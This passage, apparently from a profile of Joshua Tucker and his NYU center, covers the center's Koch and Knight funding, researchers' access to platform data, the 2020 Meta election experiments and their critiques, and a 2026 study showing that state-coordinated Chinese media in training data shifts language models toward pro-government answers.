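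Koch's money attracts suspicion because the industrialist Charles Koch has spent decades promoting free markets through universities, think tanks and political groups. The Center for Media and Democracy, a watchdog group, highlighted a $3 million payment to NYU for its center in a review of the Charles Koch Foundation's 2022 giving. Its criticism concerns Koch's university grants in general. Earlier agreements with George Mason University gave the foundation a say in hiring and firing academics, and the group calculated that 45 percent of the foundation's university funding from 2018 to 2022 went to institutions with no published agreement. NYU is not one of these, because the foundation's *Major Grant Agreements* includes the 2019 agreement.

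Kamola and colleagues (2025) do not think publication settles the matter. In *From Direct to Diffuse Donor Influence*, they examined 72 Koch agreements signed since 1990 and found that contracts up to 2013 often put donors on hiring committees. Later contracts dropped this and used the language of academic freedom, but often paid for centers run by named individuals. They argue that a donor who can choose the director still has considerable influence over what research gets done.

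The center answers with a general policy covering all its donors. According to CSMaP's *Funding*, the center promises no products to donors of general support, who include Knight and Koch. Donors to particular projects agree with the center on a topic but not on results, and no funder can block publication. These rules protect researchers' findings but do not address a donor's choice of whom to support. The Charles Koch Foundation's *New York University Launches New Center to Study How Information Flows Online* (2019) recommended an article by Tucker, Nagler and Andrew Guess which found that few Americans had shared fake news on Facebook in 2016. A foundation wary of regulation might well like that conclusion, but Koch's money cannot have produced it, because the article came out months before the grant began.

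Concerns about Knight's program were milder. In *Digital Democracy*, an assessment the foundation published, Wihbey (2020) reported that outside experts wanted Knight to avoid any appearance of partisanship in its grants and wondered who would pay for the field later.

That was a reasonable worry. Tucker's CV, which runs into 2025, lists no grant of similar size to replace the two that ended that August. It lists three smaller ones that continued past that date: $1.2 million from the NSF to test how social media affects well-being and animosity, $524,684 from the NSF for a network of researchers, and $249,550 from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for work on propaganda in AI models. They total about $2 million, all for specific projects, whereas Knight and Koch had supplied $10 million that the center could spend as it chose. Google also gave an unrestricted gift of $95,000 in 2024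 for a study comparing ordinary search engines with AI-based search. Google sells both kinds of product, so its interest in the results is more direct than Koch's.

### People and leadership

Nagler and Tucker remain the faculty directors, and the 2023–2024 report lists Zeve Sanderson as executive director. Bonneau no longer appears among the directors. At the time of the report, the center had 18 full-time research and operations staff and 45 active projects. In one academic year it published nine peer-reviewed articles, and the two faculty directors taught or supervised more than two dozen students.

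Doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows do much of the center's research, so they are often listed first on its papers. More than 40 former members now work in universities and industry. In 2023–2024, Hannah Waight left for a sociology post at the University of Oregon and Patrick Wu for a computer science post at American University. The center helped NYU recruit two professors, Christopher Barrie in sociology and Jennifer Allen at the business school.

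### The case for access to platform data

The lab's early studies were possible because Twitter let outsiders collect public posts cheaply and in bulk. Facebook was much larger but gave outsiders much less access. In 2020 Tucker and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, edited *Social Media and Democracy*, a collection in which specialists review the research on misinformation, polarization, hate speech and related subjects, and discuss what reforms might help. Many of the chapters are limited by the fact that the companies hold most of the data needed to answer the questions.

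Persily and Tucker took up this problem in their conclusion. Platform employees can study almost anything users do, but their company decides what to publish. Meanwhile, lawmakers are writing rules for an industry whose effects nobody outside it can measure. Independent researchers therefore need access to the data, with safeguards for users' privacy. The two editors returned to the subject in a 2021 Brookings Institution essay, which proposed that efforts to fix social media "start with independent research".

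Privacy is a serious problem for this argument. The political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through a university researcher, and the scandal that broke in 2018 gave platforms a legitimate reason to deny academics access to data, as well as an excuse to do so. Access on a company's terms also has drawbacks, as Tucker later learned in the 2020 election study with Meta.

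Since then, researchers' access has mostly worsened. According to the 2023–2024 report, most platforms had restricted or ended it. The center joined more than 50 organizations and individuals in urging Meta to keep CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, fully working. In two cases about state social media laws, it also asked the U.S. Supreme Court to leave room for transparency requirements. In 2024 and 2025, it sent the European Commission and Ofcom, the British regulator, comments on researchers' access.

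The center has also begun to collect more data directly from users, with their consent. About 4,000 Americans answered its surveys in 2023–2024, and it asks respondents to share their social media data or install a browser extension that records the websites they visit. An Android app captures what people see on their phones. This approach links opinions to online behavior, as the study of Russian accounts did, and platforms can't cut it off as easily. But it covers thousands of volunteers, who may differ from people who refuse, and researchers can't use it to reconstruct a network of 130 million accounts.

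### The change of name

On January 27, 2026, the center became the Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics and changed its abbreviation from CSMaP to CSMAP. CSMaP's *Introducing the Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics* explains that a growing share of the center's research no longer dealt explicitly with social media. Its AI research had come to include using AI as a tool for social science, studying the political consequences of people's conversations with AI, and looking for the sources of political bias in large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

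The center had approached AI with some of the skepticism it had developed about trolls and fake news. In January 2024 its researchers argued in a piece for Brookings that AI might affect that year's elections less than many people feared. They worried more about the "liar's dividend", the advantage politicians gain when they can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. By the end of the year the center judged that fears of a flood of AI disinformation had been largely overblown. Its work on bias in the models themselves was only beginning, and Templeton's grant for the study of propaganda had started that September.

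## The study with Meta and the research on AI

In early 2020 Facebook, later renamed Meta, began working with outside academics to study how its platforms affected that year's American presidential election. Tucker led the academic team with Talia Stroud, a communication professor at the University of Texas at Austin. Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, who had founded Social Science One to arrange such partnerships, recommended the two to the company. Stroud and Tucker then invited other members of Social Science One, and nearly all accepted, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that they chose 15 colleagues.

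### Who controlled the study

Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports that the lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis plan and the text of each paper, and that Meta could not block publication of any result. The teams also registered their plans before they had the data, which makes it harder to change the research questions to fit the results.

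Meta kept control of the data. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the project's independent observer, described the arrangement in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics never had individual users' raw data on their own computers. They checked code and sometimes watched on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it. Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. It let the academics test switching existing features on or off, but not invent new ones that might reduce polarization.

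### The chronological feed

Facebook and Instagram normally use an algorithm to decide which posts each user sees first. Critics had suggested going back to a chronological feed, with the newest posts at the top. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues tested this idea in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023). From September 24 to December 23, 2020, they randomly gave some consenting users a chronological feed and left the others with the algorithm.

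Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, and the share of uncivil content fell by almost half. The researchers had expected polarization to fall, but they found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

Three months may be too short to change views that people have held for years. Iyer also notes that these users' friends still had the algorithm, so it still influenced which posts reached them. The experiment therefore shows the effects of one person switching, which could differ from the effects of everyone switching.

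### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

The deactivation experiment went further by paying people to stay off a platform. Allcott and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27 percent of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Because both groups were paid to stay off for at least a week, comparing them measures only the effect of the five additional weeks.

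Leaving Facebook lowered an index of political participation by 0.167 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. Leaving Instagram lowered it by 0.090. Most of the decline came from people posting less about politics and signing fewer online petitions. Voter turnout hardly changed.

People who left Facebook also knew less about recent news, by 0.098 standard deviations. That is less than a fifth of the gap between people with and without college degrees. Those who left may have become slightly better at recognizing false stories, but this result was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

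The estimated effect on vote choice also fell just short of statistical significance. It suggested that leaving Facebook reduced support for Donald Trump by the equivalent of 1.3 percent of his voters switching to Joe Biden. An effect that large could matter in a close election, so the experiment does not rule out that Facebook influenced the vote.

The article describes the effects on polarization as close to zero. After five weeks away from Facebook, the estimated reduction in hostility between the parties' supporters was 0.031 standard deviations, which is small compared with the differences between people and was not statistically significant. But the article also cites research showing that this hostility has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. If the estimate is right, the five weeks offset about a year and a half of that growth.

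Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than one in 500 ended up in the main sample. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users more closely, but people willing to leave for $150 may still differ from those who are not. In an earlier experiment, before the 2018 midterms, leaving Facebook had reduced polarization on political issues by 0.10 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people see so much political news during a presidential election that leaving one platform makes less difference.

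### The other papers

The study's first four papers, which included the feed experiment, came out in *Science* and *Nature* on July 27, 2023. For another of the four, *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, the researchers removed reshared posts from some users' feeds. These users saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, but their polarization did not measurably change. For a third, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, the researchers showed 23,377 users about a third less content from politically like-minded sources and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes.

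*Asymmetric Ideological Segregation in Exposure to Political News on Facebook* was an observational study of the audiences for political news among 208 million American users. Liberals and conservatives saw largely different stories, and most sources of misinformation had conservative audiences. These findings were less favorable to Meta than those of the experiments.

*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* appeared in *Sociological Science* in December 2024. A 2025 working paper by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow, Tucker and others used the deactivation experiment to measure effects on emotional well-being. Deactivating Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.041.

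*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, published by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, used samples of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. The researchers removed political ads from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the election and detected no effect on knowledge, polarization, turnout or campaign contributions. Most presidential ads had targeted the party's own supporters, which may help explain why removing them had no detectable effect.

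### "Independence by permission"

Wagner observed about 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He concluded in *Science* that the research was rigorous and trustworthy. But he also concluded that the partnership should not be a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission", meaning they could work freely only on what Meta let them study.

As an example, Wagner told Hendrix that one team had asked Meta for data on who follows whom, and Meta had said no. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that network data would have been possible and that another team was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding or whether Meta's staff did not volunteer what they knew.

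The order of publication also favored Meta. Its researchers recommended finishing the platform experiments first, and they had told Wagner that they expected the smallest effects from these papers. Starting with the experiments made scientific sense, because they are quicker to analyze and easier to publish in leading journals. But as a result, many of the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarization.

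Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, encouraged that reading when he said in a statement that the papers added to evidence that the platforms alone do not cause harmful polarization. Wagner objected that no serious scholar had said they were the only cause. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers, but it waited after Tucker and Stroud protested strongly.

The academics defend the project mainly by pointing to their agreement with Meta, which gave them control over the analysis and stopped the company from suppressing results. These terms address the suspicion that Meta dictated the findings, but Wagner's criticism is about which data and experiments were available. Participants told Times Higher Education that the project showed the value of access, but people involved also warned against using the same model again (*Is Facebook election project a model for research on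 big tech?*, 2023).

Before the 2024 election, Senator Edward Markey wrote to Meta that he had learned it was not repeating the project, and urged it to reconsider. The 2020 data are still open to other researchers. In *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available*, ICPSR, an archive at the University of Michigan, invited them to check and extend the findings.

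Tucker has since supported methods that need less help from the platforms. CSMAP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) introduces a *Science* article in which he and Jennifer Allen discussed an experiment that used a browser extension and a language model to reorder people's feeds. He also belongs to a team led by Steve Rathje that planned to test the effects of cutting back on social media for two weeks, in 23 countries during 2026. That experiment should help show whether the American results hold elsewhere.

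### The emergency changes to the news feed

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues found a different problem with the chronological-feed experiment (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, 2024). The comparison group was supposed to have Facebook's normal algorithm, but Meta made 63 temporary changes to it around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The paper on the experiment did not report these changes.

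Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 percent during a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues had reported that content from such outlets was 40.9 percent less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Some of that difference may therefore have come from emergency measures that Meta later withdrew.

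If the changes caused the whole 24 percent drop and did not affect the chronological feed, Facebook's ordinary algorithm would still have shown about 22 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. Its advantage would shrink by almost half. This estimate is approximate because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the changes did not cover the whole experiment.

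The result on polarization is harder to adjust. If the changes made the algorithmic feed less divisive than usual, the experiment may have understated the ordinary algorithm's harm. Guess and colleagues had cautioned in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caution was fair, but readers could not learn from it that this algorithm had changed during the study.

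*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later response to two members of the academic team, broadened the dispute. It argues that relying on a platform's own categories and classifiers makes findings hard for others to replicate. The criticism about emergency changes applies less to the deactivation experiment, because Meta restored the accounts the day after the election.

### How state media influence AI models

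Developers train a large language model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, before adjusting how the model answers questions. *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, examines what happens when a government has written or directed part of that text. Hannah Waight, formerly at Tucker's center, and Eddie Yang of Purdue University led the work, and Tucker was one of seven authors.

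They focused on China, where they could identify state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government writes, scripts or directs, whichever outlet prints it. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping. Then they searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long passages that matched the wording of these articles.

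About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the total, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached almost 24 percent for some keywords. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would not remove most of this text.

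Companies do not publish what they train their commercial models on, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence. They took 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced the rest. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. This suggests that the text was in their training data, but not that it changed their answers about politics.

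To test that, the researchers further trained Llama 2, a model whose parameters are public. They made separate versions using scripted news, other state-controlled news about the same topics and dates, and ordinary Chinese web text. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in almost 80 percent of comparisons on questions asked in Chinese. If the training had had no effect, the figure would have been about 50 percent.

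All three kinds of text moved the answers in the government's favor, but scripted news moved them most. It had a larger effect than other state-controlled news, which suggests that the scripting itself had an effect beyond that of the events covered. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model said that it was, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model said that China was a democracy.

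This is the paper's direct causal evidence that state-coordinated text can change a model's answers. But the model was fairly small and had little previous training in Chinese, and nobody outside the companies that make commercial models knows how closely the procedure resembles the way those models are trained.

The researchers next put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, without knowing each answer's original language. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favorable to the Chinese government 75.3 percent of the time. For other questions, the figure was about 50 percent. The pattern also appeared with real users' questions about Xi or the Communist Party, although another language model judged those answers.

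Because the questions differed only in language, these tests show that language affects the answers, but not why. Chinese writers might speak more favorably of China even without state direction, and a model could learn that too. The Llama experiment makes state-coordinated media a plausible explanation, but it cannot show how much of the difference those media cause.

Finally, the researchers compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models tended to give more pro-government answers in the country's own language, relative to English. This result is correlational. Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of government control of the media. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single part of their evidence is decisive, but argue that state media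 control best explains it as a whole.

### Tests on newer models

The main tests used models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which were old by the time the paper appeared. Solomon Messing, a co-author, repeated several of the tests on models available in 2026 and published the results on a companion website.

Every newer model still gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The newer models also completed far more of the state-media phrases than the older ones. Larger models tend to memorize more text of every kind, so this increase is not evidence of more propaganda in their training.

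DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was strongly favorable to the government in both languages. This exposes a weakness in the method, because a model that is equally biased in Chinese and English would show no gap between them. A company could also hide the gap by translating every question into English before the model answers.

Messing's tests largely answer the objection that the results applied only to old models, but they come from the original team, so an independent replication would still be useful. Waight, Yang and colleagues disclose on the companion site, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, that Messing accepted a job at Google DeepMind after *Nature* had accepted the paper.

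### Tucker on AI in 2026

Messing used an AI agent, a program that can carry out a series of tasks by itself, to help build the companion site. He and Tucker had argued in a Brookings Institution article on March 3, 2026, that such agents might give social scientists more opportunity to present their research to the public.

Tucker's comments to journalists that year dealt mostly with how people use AI in politics. CSMAP's *In the Media* collects several of them. On September 30 he told Newsweek that researchers would have an "enormous blind spot" because most chatbot conversations are private, whereas much of social media happened in public. This is a more difficult version of the access problem he had worked on for years. In 2023 he had joined others in proposing that AI companies help users donate records of their conversations to researchers. Such donations would help, although the volunteers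 might not be typical users.

On October 21 Tucker told Snopes that politicians had already begun in 2024 to dismiss real events as fake. His example was Trump, who disliked the size of an opponent's crowds and called the images deepfakes. Tucker's center had warned of this "liar's dividend" before that election.

Tucker told the news agency AFP on November 27 that some deepfakes spread political misinformation, while others are there to attract attention. A video of a politician flying in a cape isn't meant to convince anyone that the politician can fly. This suggests that counting AI-made videos is a poor way to measure deception.

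### Current roles and honors

In 2025 NYU appointed Tucker the Julius Silver, Roslyn S. Silver, and Enid Silver Winslow Professor. He still directs the Jordan Center and co-directs the renamed Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics. He also advises the consultancy Kroll on geopolitical risk and serves on the planning committee of an international project that coordinates election surveys.

The data company Clarivate included Tucker in its lists of the most cited one percent of researchers by field in 2024 and 2025. He did much of the cited work as part of large teams. In 2026 the Midwest Political Science Association gave its award for the best paper in political behavior to him and a team led by Tiago Ventura.

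Tucker and Persily, who edited *Social Media and Democracy* together, also lead the American Political Science Association's 2025–2026 presidential task force on AI, politics and political science. Its subjects include AI's effects on politics and the use of AI in research.
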